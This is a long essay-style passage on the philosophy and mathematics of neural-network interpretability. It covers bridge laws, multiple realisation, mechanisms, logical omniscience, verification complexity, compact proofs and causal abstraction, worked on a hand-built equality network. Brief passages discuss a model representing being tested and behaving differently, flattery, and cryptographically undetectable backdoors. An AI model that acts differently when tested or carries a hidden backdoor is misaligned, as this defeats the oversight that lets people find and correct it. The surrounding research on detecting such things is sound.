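For the string-closing model, let $S_1$ be "the model takes the string to be double-quoted" and $S_2$ be "the model predicts a double mark". Let $P_1$ be "channel 460 is positive at the opening mark" and $P_2$ be "the model scores a double mark higher than a single one". If the two bridge laws and the lower-level law $P_1x \to P_2x$ all hold, then the higher-level regularity $S_1x \to S_2x$ follows. The bridge from $S_2$ to $P_2$ is close to a definition. The bridge from $S_1$ to $P_1$ is much less secure, because it requires that a positive number in a channel amount to taking the string to be double-quoted.

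Fodor noticed that a bridge law stating only a correlation would leave open whether the higher-level event was a separate event from the lower-level one. Many philosophers therefore read bridge laws as identities between events. If such laws held for all networks, the Hesperus model would fit descriptions like $S_1$ and $P_1$ quite well. Anyone who learned the laws could translate between the two vocabularies as freely as between two names for Venus.

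### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known reason to doubt that there are such laws. In a 1967 paper, quoted in Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he considered the theory that pain is a brain state. Its defenders must find one physical and chemical state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and that could never occur in a creature unable to feel pain. Putnam thought it very unlikely that such a state exists. Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if different physical states can realise it, as Putnam thought was probably true of pain.

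Fodor extended the argument to other sciences with an example from economics. Gresham's law, usually summed up as "bad money drives out good", concerns monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated conditions joined by "or". Fodor concluded that every particular event may be physical even if not every kind of event in economics or psychology matches a kind in physics.

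The argument carries over to networks. Suppose two networks close strings by different mechanisms, $m_1$ and $m_2$. If closing strings were identical with both $m_1$ and $m_2$, then $m_1$ and $m_2$ would be identical with each other, and they are not. There is also no reason to identify closing strings with one mechanism rather than the other.

Fodor also thought a single nervous system might reach the same psychological end by many neurological means. GPT-2 small is a modest example. The circuit Wang and colleagues found in it for choosing the right name includes attention heads that take over much of the copying when researchers delete the heads that normally do it.

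The argument rules out inferring a particular mechanism from a behaviour on the grounds that the two are the same thing. It doesn't show that mechanisms vary widely in practice. Networks with the same architecture and similar training data might usually learn the same mechanism, and we can find out only by studying them.

### Kim's reply

Kim accepts that mental states have many realisations but thinks Putnam and Fodor drew the wrong conclusion from this. He compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures. "Jade is green" looks like a law that millions of samples have confirmed. But if we discovered that all those samples were jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite.

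Suppose a researcher tests a hundred models that close strings with the correct quotation mark and finds that a stray apostrophe confuses them all. If all hundred copy the most recent quotation mark, her result is no evidence about models that keep track of the opening mark. Models that do the same task well may use different mechanisms, so a finding about some of them need not extend to the others.

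In place of universal bridge laws, Kim proposes laws restricted to systems with a particular structure. In symbols, if a system has structure $S$, then it has the higher-level property $M$ exactly when it has the lower-level property $P$:

$$S \to (M \leftrightarrow P)$$

Human pain might reduce to one kind of state and octopus pain to another, which Kim calls local reductions. The double arrow in $M \leftrightarrow P$ makes the state $P$ both necessary and sufficient for the property $M$. Kim argues that anyone designing a system needs both conditions to control when the property is absent as well as when it is present. For the same reason, an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour from a network cannot stop at finding one mechanism that produces it. If spare attention heads can take over when that mechanism is removed, $P$ has to be "this mechanism or that one", which Kim allows.

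A local reduction applies only to systems that share the relevant structure. Kim grants that such structures might be so narrow that hardly any individuals share them. He says this would not affect his metaphysical point, though research into them might no longer be worth the effort. For interpretability it would be a serious practical problem, because an explanation of one network would apply to exact copies, but researchers might have to start again after retraining.

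Kim also concludes that if the states that realise pain differ greatly, pain is not a proper scientific kind and there can be no single science of it. This is because sciences, in his view, sort things by their causal powers, and each instance of pain has just the causal powers of the state that realises it. Ned Block had asked what dog pains and human pains would then have in common that makes them pains. Kim answers that they share a pattern of causes and effects, which is all that Block's own functionalist view provides.

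McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects Kim's conclusion about scientific kinds. Gao and colleagues' work on brackets shows why the matter is hard to settle for networks. They predicted a mistake that a sparse model would make on long nested lists, and ordinary dense models made it too. Perhaps the same pattern of error holds across different mechanisms, as Fodor would expect. But the dense models may average over the text just as the sparse one does, in which case the result fits Kim's view equally well.

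### Defining a state by its role

David Lewis had already shown how to identify a mental state with different physical states in different creatures. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) begins with a detective telling the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests know nothing about X, Y and Z except what the story tells them. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

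Lewis thought that terms for mental states get their meaning in a similar way, from common knowledge about what causes those states and what they cause. An identity then follows from two premises:

- Mental state M is the occupant of causal role R (by definition).
- Neural state N is the occupant of causal role R (by physiological discovery).
- Therefore M is N.

We can define the "quote-type signal" as the internal state that the opening quotation mark sets and that determines the closing one. If experiments show that channel 460 fills this role in Gao and colleagues' model, then the signal in that model is the activity of channel 460. The phrase may refer to something else in another model, just as "Jones's favourite number" would refer to another number if Jones had different tastes. Lewis allows that such an identity might hold only for one species or one person.

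His account requires that only one state fill the role. If two states fill it equally well, the term names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. But the account allows small errors. If the detective gets one time wrong, "X" still names Plum, because Plum fits the story closely enough. Many labels for network features need this tolerance, because the components fit their labels on most inputs but not all. Lewis admits it is hard to say what counts as close enough.

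The answer also depends a lot on how we define the role. Suppose "the model's representation of being tested" means whatever state is active during tests and inactive otherwise. A direction could fill that role without affecting anything the model does. If the role also includes making the model behave differently, researchers have to intervene on the direction to find out whether it qualifies. Two teams that defined the representation differently could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether they had found it.

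When Lewis's argument succeeds, it shows that a description by role and a description by location refer to the same internal state. The role includes the behaviour as one of that state's effects, so the argument does not make the mechanism identical with the behaviour it produces.

### Mechanisms of a phenomenon

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed an account of explanation that relied less on laws, and philosophers who developed this approach became known as the new mechanists. As Rabiza summarises it, a mechanism consists of entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen similarly describe a mechanism in terms of parts, their operations and their organisation. On both accounts, a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, so we cannot say which parts belong to it until we have said what that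 phenomenon is.

The phenomenon Wang and colleagues chose to explain affected what they found in GPT-2 small. They measured how much higher the model scored the correct name than the other name in the sentence. A component that raised both scores equally would not change this measure, so it would not belong to the mechanism. But it might well matter to a researcher asking why the model produces a name there at all. A finding about "the mechanism for choosing the name" therefore contains a description of behaviour.

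New mechanists call this kind of explanation constitutive, meaning that it explains what a whole does by what its parts do and how they work together. A different kind of explanation would cite earlier events, such as training on a lot of code with matching quotation marks.

Craver suggested a test, known as mutual manipulability, for which parts of a system belong to the mechanism for a behaviour. A part's activity belongs to the mechanism if researchers can change the behaviour by intervening on that activity, and can also change the activity by intervening on the behaviour. Requiring both is meant to exclude background conditions. For example, stopping someone's heart will prevent her from remembering a list of words, but asking her to remember the words has little effect on her heart.

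Channel 460 should pass this test. Changing its sign at the opening mark should shift the prediction, and getting the model to close a double-quoted string instead of a single-quoted one changes the sign. Without its query, the layer 10 attention head would not favour the opening mark over other positions, but the query is constant, whichever kind of string the model closes. On a strict reading, the query would therefore count as background, although Gao and colleagues' explanation depends on it.

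Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016) raised a more general objection. Craver relies on a theory of causation in which an intervention on one thing tests its influence on another only if the intervention affects the second solely through the first. But the behaviour of a whole consists of the activities of its parts, so any intervention that changes the behaviour also changes some of the parts directly. The top-down half of the test therefore seems to treat the relation between a whole and its parts as causal.

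Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich later revised the test in response. In their version, top-down experiments set off the whole process by changing its starting conditions, and a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output. This fits interpretability research well, since researchers usually change a model's behaviour by changing its input. But almost every component of a network lies between input and output, so researchers still have to decide how large an effect a component must have to count as part of the mechanism.

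### Whether to separate mechanistic from behavioural study

Williams and colleagues use the new mechanists' account to argue that opposing "mechanistic" to "behavioural" approaches is "at best, misleading". Research into a mechanism begins by describing a behaviour that needs explaining, and researchers who intervene on components often judge the result by its effect on behaviour. Williams and colleagues add that interpretability researchers underuse purely behavioural studies. A benchmark score reveals little about mechanisms, but responses to unusual inputs and patterns of failure can be signatures of a particular algorithm.

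They also point out that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron firing can be a single step in one explanation and the process to be explained in another, so no single level of description is the mechanistic one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the two more sharply. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's internal steps, meaning that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations there over some range of inputs. An explanation can therefore get every output right and still be wrong about how the model produces them.

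The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Williams and colleagues are mostly discussing evidence, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi are discussing what an explanation claims. If we say that a model copies the most recent quotation mark when it really tracks the opening one, our explanation describes the wrong process but may still predict every tested output correctly. Testing the model on a single string with an apostrophe in it could expose the mistake without anyone looking inside the model, so behaviour can be good evidence about a mechanism, as Williams and colleagues say. But the explanation would be wrong even if nobody ran that test, because matching a model's outputs is not the same as describing its process correctly.

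CLIP's mistakes on objects with written labels also suggest that findings about internals and findings about behaviour have different uses. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed these mistakes, and that testing every possible image is impossible. Knowing that some neurons respond to both words and pictures gives researchers a reason to try written labels, but they need to test CLIP on labelled objects to learn how often it makes the mistake.

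If the analyst finds direction 4,112 active on some input, and another team calls the same direction "T", she needs only that identity to conclude that T is active. The Hesperus model covers this kind of relabelling, but not the inferences that safety researchers usually care about. To conclude that the network represents the input as a test, she needs the realisation claim that activity along direction 4,112 in this network amounts to representing a test. To predict that the network would behave worse if it did not represent the input as a test, she also needs a causal claim, which she could check by suppressing the direction and watching the outputs. The realisation claim might be true and the causal claim false, since a network could represent a test as a test and behave well for other reasons.

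## If the weights fix the outputs, why does knowing the weights not tell us the behaviour?

Anyone who has a network's weights and an input can calculate the output. They don't first have to discover an identity, as stargazers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. But calculating outputs one at a time is a slow way to learn what a network does in general, and even someone who knows every weight of a nine-unit network can easily miss a mistake it makes.

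### A network worked by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that takes four numbers and compares the first two with the last two. Its task is to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal numbers or both contain unequal ones. For example, the pairs in (3, 3, 5, 5) are alike, and so are those in (3, 4, 5, 9), but those in (3, 3, 5, 9) are not. An output of zero means "alike" and a positive output means "not alike". The weights form three matrices, one for each layer. The table lists them unit by unit, with each unit's weights on the four numbers it receives:

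| Unit | First number | Second number | Third number | Fourth number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, unit B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, unit C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Layer 1, unit D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Layer 2, unit A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Layer 2, unit B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2, unit C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2, unit D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output unit | 1 | 1 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

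Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This describes the network completely, but few people could tell from it whether the network ever makes a mistake.

To find out, we can follow an input $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ through the layers. The first two units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. At most one of these is positive, and they add up to the difference $d_1 = |x_1 - x_2|$. The other two units do the same for $d_2 = |x_3 - x_4|$. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_2 - d_1)$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the last layer combines them into

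$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big)$$

The minus sign is essential because with a plus sign the output would be positive whenever either pair was unequal. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, gives the same formula for a larger version of the network, with $1 - \varepsilon$ in place of 0.99.

If both pairs are equal, then $d_1 = d_2 = 0$ and the output is zero, which is right. If only one pair is equal, the output is 0.01 times the other difference. That is positive, so it is right too. If both pairs are unequal, call the larger difference $a$ and the smaller one $b$. Before the final ReLU, the network has

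$$(a - b) - 0.99\,(a + b) = 0.01a - 1.99b$$

This should not be positive, but it is whenever $a > 199b$. The network is therefore wrong exactly when both differences are non-zero and one is more than 199 times the other. For example, it correctly gives 0 on (199, 0, 1, 0) but incorrectly gives 0.01 on (200, 0, 1, 0).

Testing the network on all 10,000 combinations of the digits 0 to 9 would not reveal this, because no difference between two digits is more than nine times another non-zero difference. Testing it on all 1.6 billion combinations of whole numbers up to 199 would not reveal it either. If we also allow the number 200, the network fails on 1,600 of about 1.63 billion inputs, or roughly one in a million. But if we draw the four numbers at random between 0 and 1, it fails about once in 150 tries. The same weights can therefore look flawless or fairly unreliable, depending on which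 inputs we test.

Geiger, Harding and Icard match the network to a logic circuit whose inputs are all 0 or 1, and the network is always right on those inputs. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would make it work on more inputs, because it fails only when one difference is more than $(2 - \varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times the other. But a designer cannot remove the mistakes entirely this way, because setting $\varepsilon$ to zero makes the output zero for every input.

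These weights are tidy because people chose them by hand. Geiger and colleagues also discuss a network trained on the same kind of task, and report that looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it compares the pairs in this way.

### Knowing something without knowing what follows from it

An analyst could memorise the three matrices and still not know that the output on (200, 0, 1, 0) is 0.01, although this follows from them. She would have to do the arithmetic first. This sounds obvious, but a standard theory of knowledge implies the opposite. In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed, roughly, that a person knows something if it is true in every possible world that her information leaves open. Suppose she knows $p$, and $p$ entails $q$. Then $q$ is true in all those worlds too, so

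$$Kp, \quad p \text{ entails } q \quad \therefore \quad Kq$$

On this theory, everyone knows all the consequences of what they know, along with every truth of mathematics. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. The principle is far stronger than the closure principle that Dretske and Nozick rejected, because it applies even if the analyst deduces nothing.

The problem is especially hard for Robert Stalnaker, who identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on his view they all have the same content. "The function with these weights gives 0.01 on (200, 0, 1, 0)" would have the same content as "2 + 2 = 4", so an analyst who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 would already know the function's output.

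Stalnaker accepts this and tries to explain why she still seems ignorant. He suggests that she lacks knowledge about symbols. She doesn't know that this particular formula expresses a truth, and she could fail to know that even if there is only one necessary truth to express. Hartry Field and others objected that this explanation faces the same problem. The analyst knows what each symbol means and how the symbols combine, and it follows that the formula is true, so by the same principle she should know that too.

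Stalnaker also suggests that people's beliefs fall into separate fragments, which they use for different purposes. David Lewis gave an example from Princeton. He once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never used all three beliefs at once, so he didn't notice the conflict. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea into a theory of decisions, in which people have separate degrees of belief for each kind of choice they might face.

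This describes the analyst rather well. She can use what she knows about the weights to recite any row of the table, but not to say whether the network can handle (200, 0, 1, 0). Doing the calculation lets her use the same information for a new purpose. But on Stalnaker's account, each fragment still includes all its own consequences. If she has all three matrices in mind at once, as she might when they are on a single page, the theory again implies that she knows every output.

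Other philosophers conclude that sets of possible worlds are too coarse to be the contents of beliefs. They call a distinction hyperintensional if it separates things that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. One way to draw such distinctions is to use Frege's senses. Another is to add impossible worlds to the theory, including one where the network has these weights and yet gives zero on (200, 0, 1, 0). The analyst has not ruled that world out, so she does not know the output.

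But it is hard to say which impossible worlds to include. If we include all of them, someone could know that both pairs are unequal without knowing that the first pair is. If we exclude any world that breaks an obvious rule of inference, people know whatever follows by one obvious step, and repeating such steps makes them omniscient again. Neural networks show this problem especially clearly, because every step is a multiplication, an addition or a comparison with zero, which a schoolchild could do, but a large language model takes many billions of such steps to produce a token.

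These theories disagree about how to describe the analyst's ignorance, but they all imply that she can remedy it without any new fact about the network. She only has to calculate, whereas the stargazer needed astronomical observations. She could also run the network on a computer, much as people use a pocket calculator to learn that 137 times 28 is 3,836.

### What someone could work out from the weights alone

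Chalmers and Jackson's dispute with Block and Stalnaker over water is about what an ideal reasoner, with unlimited time and calculating ability, could work out from a complete low-level description. In 2001 Chalmers and Jackson argued that such a reasoner could work out all ordinary truths about the world a priori. Their starting description contains all of microscopic physics, the facts about conscious experience (including what Mary learns when she sees red), the reasoner's own place in the world, and a statement that nothing else exists.

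They argue that a person who understands the word "water" and learns exactly what fills the lakes and how it behaves could tell that water is H₂O. The description she learns already includes any experimental results she might need. They do not claim that words like "water" have definitions. Similarly, people who understand the word "knowledge" can usually judge whether someone in a story knows something, even though nobody has found an agreed definition of it.

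Block and Stalnaker argued in 1999 that physics and the meaning of "water" are not enough to establish that water is H₂O. We can learn from physics that H₂O fills the lakes, but not that no ghostly, non-physical substance fills them as well. They held that we reject ghost water because a world with one substance is simpler, and that this preference for simplicity is part of how scientists weigh evidence, not something we learn by understanding the word. Chalmers and Jackson answer that they already rule out ghost water by stating that nothing else exists. They add that if it is rational to prefer simpler theories, we can know a priori that it is.

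We can derive a network's outputs however this dispute turns out. Calculating 0.01 from the three matrices and (200, 0, 1, 0) takes only arithmetic. We don't have to match any ordinary word, such as "water", to anything, so Block and Stalnaker have no reason to object.

The conclusion is about a mathematical function, though, which physical computers only approximate, since ordinary ones round each result to about sixteen digits. If a program starts from 198 and subtracts the two weighted differences one at a time, it wrongly outputs a tiny positive number instead of zero on (199, 0, 1, 0). If it adds the weighted differences together first, it outputs exactly zero. To predict what a particular machine will do in such borderline cases, we also need to know how it does arithmetic.

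We need to know more than the output to say that the network has made a mistake. We can calculate from the weights that the network gives 0.01 on (200, 0, 1, 0), but not that a positive output means "not alike" or that anyone wanted to compare the pairs. Someone who found the matrices without a label could work out the formula for $y$ and regard it as a good test of whether one difference is more than 199 times another, or whether exactly one of them is zero.

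We need even more information from outside the weights to apply words about purposes. An ideal reasoner with a language model's weights could predict its reply to any poem, but could not tell from the weights alone whether the reply was flattery. Whether an internal state represents being tested may depend on how the model was trained or on what its tests are like. Chalmers and Jackson can accept this, because the weights are only a small part of their starting description. They would expect someone who had the full description and understood the word "flattery" to work out whether the reply was flattery. On Block and Stalnaker's view, that person might also have to judge which overall account of the model is best, much as chemists did with water.

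### When the calculation is too long

Researchers have limited time, so it matters how fast the work grows as networks get larger. Running a network on one input takes little computation, but it is hard to verify claims about all inputs, such as the claim that a network never gives a certain kind of output.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied this problem for networks built from ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, giving zero. Once we fix which units are active, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve quickly. But $n$ units can be active or inactive in $2^n$ combinations, and in the worst case a straightforward method has to try them all. For 300 units, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

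We avoided most of this work with the four-input network. Its eight hidden units have 256 on–off patterns, but the formula depends only on which number in each pair is larger and which difference is larger. These three comparisons give eight cases, and by symmetry we only had to work through one.

Katz and colleagues described the general problem as NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which someone with the right hint can quickly confirm a "yes", meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Nobody has found a quick method for solving one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof and repaired them. Their hint was the list of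 active units rather than the input, which could have too many digits to check quickly. They also showed that the problem stays this hard with a single layer and a single output, but that quick methods exist if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose we have a long list of conditions such as "A or not B or C", and want to know whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. This problem is NP-complete. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a simple recipe for turning such a list into a ReLU network whose output counts the satisfied conditions. With 100 variables and 400 conditions, the network needs about 1,200 units besides its inputs. Anyone can read its weights and run it on a particular assignment, but finding out whether any assignment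 makes the output reach 400 means solving the puzzle.

Confirming that a network makes a mistake is usually easier than confirming that it makes none. Given the input (200, 0, 1, 0), we can check the mistake in a minute, but we know of no hint that would always let us quickly check that a network makes no mistakes. Other questions seem harder still. A network has a backdoor if a hidden trigger in its input makes it misbehave. Finding one means asking whether some trigger works on every input, and Wurm proves that one version of this problem is a level above NP in the standard ranking of difficulty. Wurm also describes how Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, if standard cryptography is secure, it is possible to plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect. Someone could know all the weights of such a network and still have no practical way to find out that it was unsafe.

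Finding the circuit that carries out a task can be just as hard as searching over inputs, so reasoning about circuits instead does not necessarily avoid the difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows this for simple layered networks, treating each neuron as a separate part. It is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on one input when the other neurons are removed. If the circuit has to reproduce the output on every input, the problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Both problems remain hard in shallow networks, and no fast algorithm reliably gets close to the smallest circuit.

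Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why some circuits match a model on the inputs researchers tested but not on others. Popular search methods remove one component at a time and keep going if the behaviour hardly changes. These methods are fast, so they probably do not solve the hard problems in general. They are better suited to the easier problem of finding a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. Such a circuit can be useful, but it may include many neurons that do nothing for the task, and it may not work on other inputs.

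These results all concern the worst case. They show that no quick method works for every network, unless most computer scientists are wrong, but not that the networks people train are hard to analyse. For example, Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, puts off choosing whether each unit is active or inactive for as long as it can, and can often ignore many of the units. They used it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for a prototype system that helps drones avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that the networks always output "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

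The hard examples in the proofs are networks that contain logic puzzles, and training might never produce such networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, though they think the evidence so far is against it. According to Wurm, Soltanalian has shown that verification stays hard even after small random changes to every weight, under a standard assumption. So the difficulty doesn't depend on exact weight settings, but a puzzle network with small random changes to its weights is still quite different from a trained network.

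### Understanding that shortens a proof

If testing every input takes too long, knowing the mechanism can sometimes replace most of the tests. We could prove that the four-input network is right on all whole numbers up to 199 by running it 1.6 billion times, or we could use its mechanism. When both pairs are unequal, $a$ is at most 199 and $b$ is at least 1, so $0.01a - 1.99b$ is at most zero. The other cases take one line each to prove.

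Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The team discovered a simple mechanism in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

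The researchers then wrote programs that use a model's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. This minimum is proven never to exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the researchers misunderstand a model, the guarantee may therefore be weak, but it won't be false. They assume that any part of the model they cannot explain lowers accuracy as much as possible.

Three of their proofs show what this costs and what it saves:

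| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Use part of the mechanism | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |

The first proof treats the model as a black box and runs it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The second proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and uses the results to reason about the rest. This takes about four million times less computation and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof relies more heavily on the mechanism and needs even less computation, but it proves far fewer answers correct.

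The models get 99.9% of inputs right, so the lower guarantees come from limits in the proofs. Part of the cause is what Gross and colleagues call noise, meaning small numbers in the weights that fit no explanation they could find. In the matrix that governs attention, the part they understood was about 620 times larger than the next largest part. A proof must still cover the possibility that all the small leftovers push the output towards a wrong answer at once. In some of their shortest proofs, the guaranteed accuracy dropped to about three in a million. A larger model has more layers in which such errors can build up, so this is a serious obstacle to using the method more widely.

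A compact proof can also test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure, in which a program takes the weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case guarantee. A good explanation should give a high guarantee with little computation. If it leaves out something important, the guarantee will be low or the proof will have to check almost everything.

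Researchers have used this test on networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members, subject to a few conditions. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A network that learns this group takes a pair of rearrangements as input, so it has only 14,400 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all in a moment. We can therefore find out what the network does without knowing its mechanism, and researchers have disagreed about what that mechanism is.

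*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that these networks represent each element as a matrix, multiply two matrices together, and convert the result back into an element. Its evidence included four separate checks on one model. In 2024 Stander and colleagues gave a rival account based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a smaller group divides a larger one into. Later that year, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* argued that both accounts had missed much of the internal structure and offered a fuller account that combined them.

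The new account led to compact proofs for a large fraction of the networks in the study. Where the proofs failed, many of the networks did not fit the account. These proofs are better evidence than a description that looks right, because a proof has to allow for everything the description leaves out. But a successful proof does not rule out other, equally good explanations. The study also shows that researchers can know a network's full behaviour and propose plausible mechanisms for it while still missing much of what happens inside.

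More recent work has not yet extended compact proofs to large models. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores building them from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations into features, but leaves constructing a full proof to future work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that compact proofs still work only on small models, and that the same is true of a method by Hadad and colleagues for finding circuits that provably match a model over a whole region of inputs.

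In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim for a more limited guarantee. They start from something observed on one input, such as which tokens receive the most attention, and try to prove that it stays true for all sufficiently similar inputs. A proof would show that the finding wasn't a fluke of that exact input, but less similar inputs could still give different results.

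A compact proof would need an exact statement of what to prove, even for larger models. Gross and colleagues' method can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. "Picks the largest number" is easy to specify, but flattery has no such specification. Researchers could use a second model to score replies for flattery and prove that the average score stays low, but they would still have to show that those scores measure flattery.

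## When does an algorithm correctly describe what a network is doing?

When every input is 0 or 1, at least two algorithms fit the four-input network's outputs. The more natural one checks whether the first two numbers are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and then checks whether those two results agree. The other compares the first number with the third and the second with the fourth, and then checks whether those results agree. Both output "alike" when an even number of the inputs are 1, and "not alike" otherwise.

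We therefore cannot determine which algorithm the network runs, or whether it runs either, by testing its outputs on all 16 binary inputs. Causal abstraction offers a way to decide, because it also compares the effects of changing an intermediate step in the algorithm and in the network.

### Matched interventions

To compare an algorithm with the network, we first describe both as causal models. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model in *Causal Abstraction* as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of others. The first algorithm becomes a logic circuit with three gates. Gate $E_1$ outputs 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and gate $E_2$ does the same for the last two. Gate $S$ outputs 1 ("alike") if $E_1$ and $E_2$ are equal. The network's variables are its thirteen units, and its functions are the weighted sums and ReLUs.

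An intervention replaces a variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other variables' functions unchanged. If we set $E_1$ to 0, the rest of the circuit computes its output as though the first pair were unequal, whatever the inputs are.

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the low-level model (the network) and $\mathcal{H}$ the high-level one (the algorithm). Write $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the network after intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ for the values that all its variables then take. We need two translations. One, $\tau$, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the other, $\omega$, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

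$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In other words, if we intervene on the network and translate the result, we get what the algorithm gives under the matching intervention. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the ordinary outputs have to match as well. The translation $\tau$ resembles one of Nagel's bridge laws, because it links the terms of two descriptions, but it also has to hold when somebody interferes with the system.

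This definition still allows rather complicated translations. A constructive abstraction is stricter. Each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables, which alone determines its value, and the groups do not overlap. Geiger and colleagues prove that every such translation consists of three steps: ignoring some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and merging values whose differences do not matter to the algorithm. They illustrate the last step with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleadingly specific, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

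### Swapping activations in the equality network

For the equality network, we can ignore the second layer and pair the first-layer units, so that A and B together correspond to $E_1$, and C and D to $E_2$. On binary inputs, A and B take the values (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). We translate (0, 0) as "equal" and the other two as "unequal". We translate an output of zero as "alike".

We can test this translation with an interchange intervention, which takes activations from a run on one input, the source, and puts them into a run on another, the base. Let the base be (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the network outputs 0.01, meaning "not alike". Let the source be (1, 0, 0, 0), where units A and B are 1 and 0. We now run the network on the base but set A and B to 1 and 0. Units C and D keep their base values, 0 and 1. Both differences are therefore 1, and the output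 is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|1 - 1| - 0.99\,(1 + 1)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1.98) = 0$$

The network has switched to "alike", and the circuit does the same. On the base, $E_1$ is 1 and $E_2$ is 0, so $S$ is 0. On the source, $E_1$ is 0. If we put that value into the base run, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are both 0, so $S$ becomes 1.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions on which a network and an algorithm give the same output. Thousands of these interventions are possible on binary inputs, but they reduce to four cases because each difference can only be 0 or 1. The network and the circuit agree in all four, so the accuracy is 100%.

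The rival algorithm fails this test. All four first-layer units are zero on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), but the first and third numbers are equal only in the first of these inputs. Nothing after the input layer can therefore record whether those two numbers are equal. So the network does not run the rival algorithm, even though its outputs match that algorithm's on every binary input.

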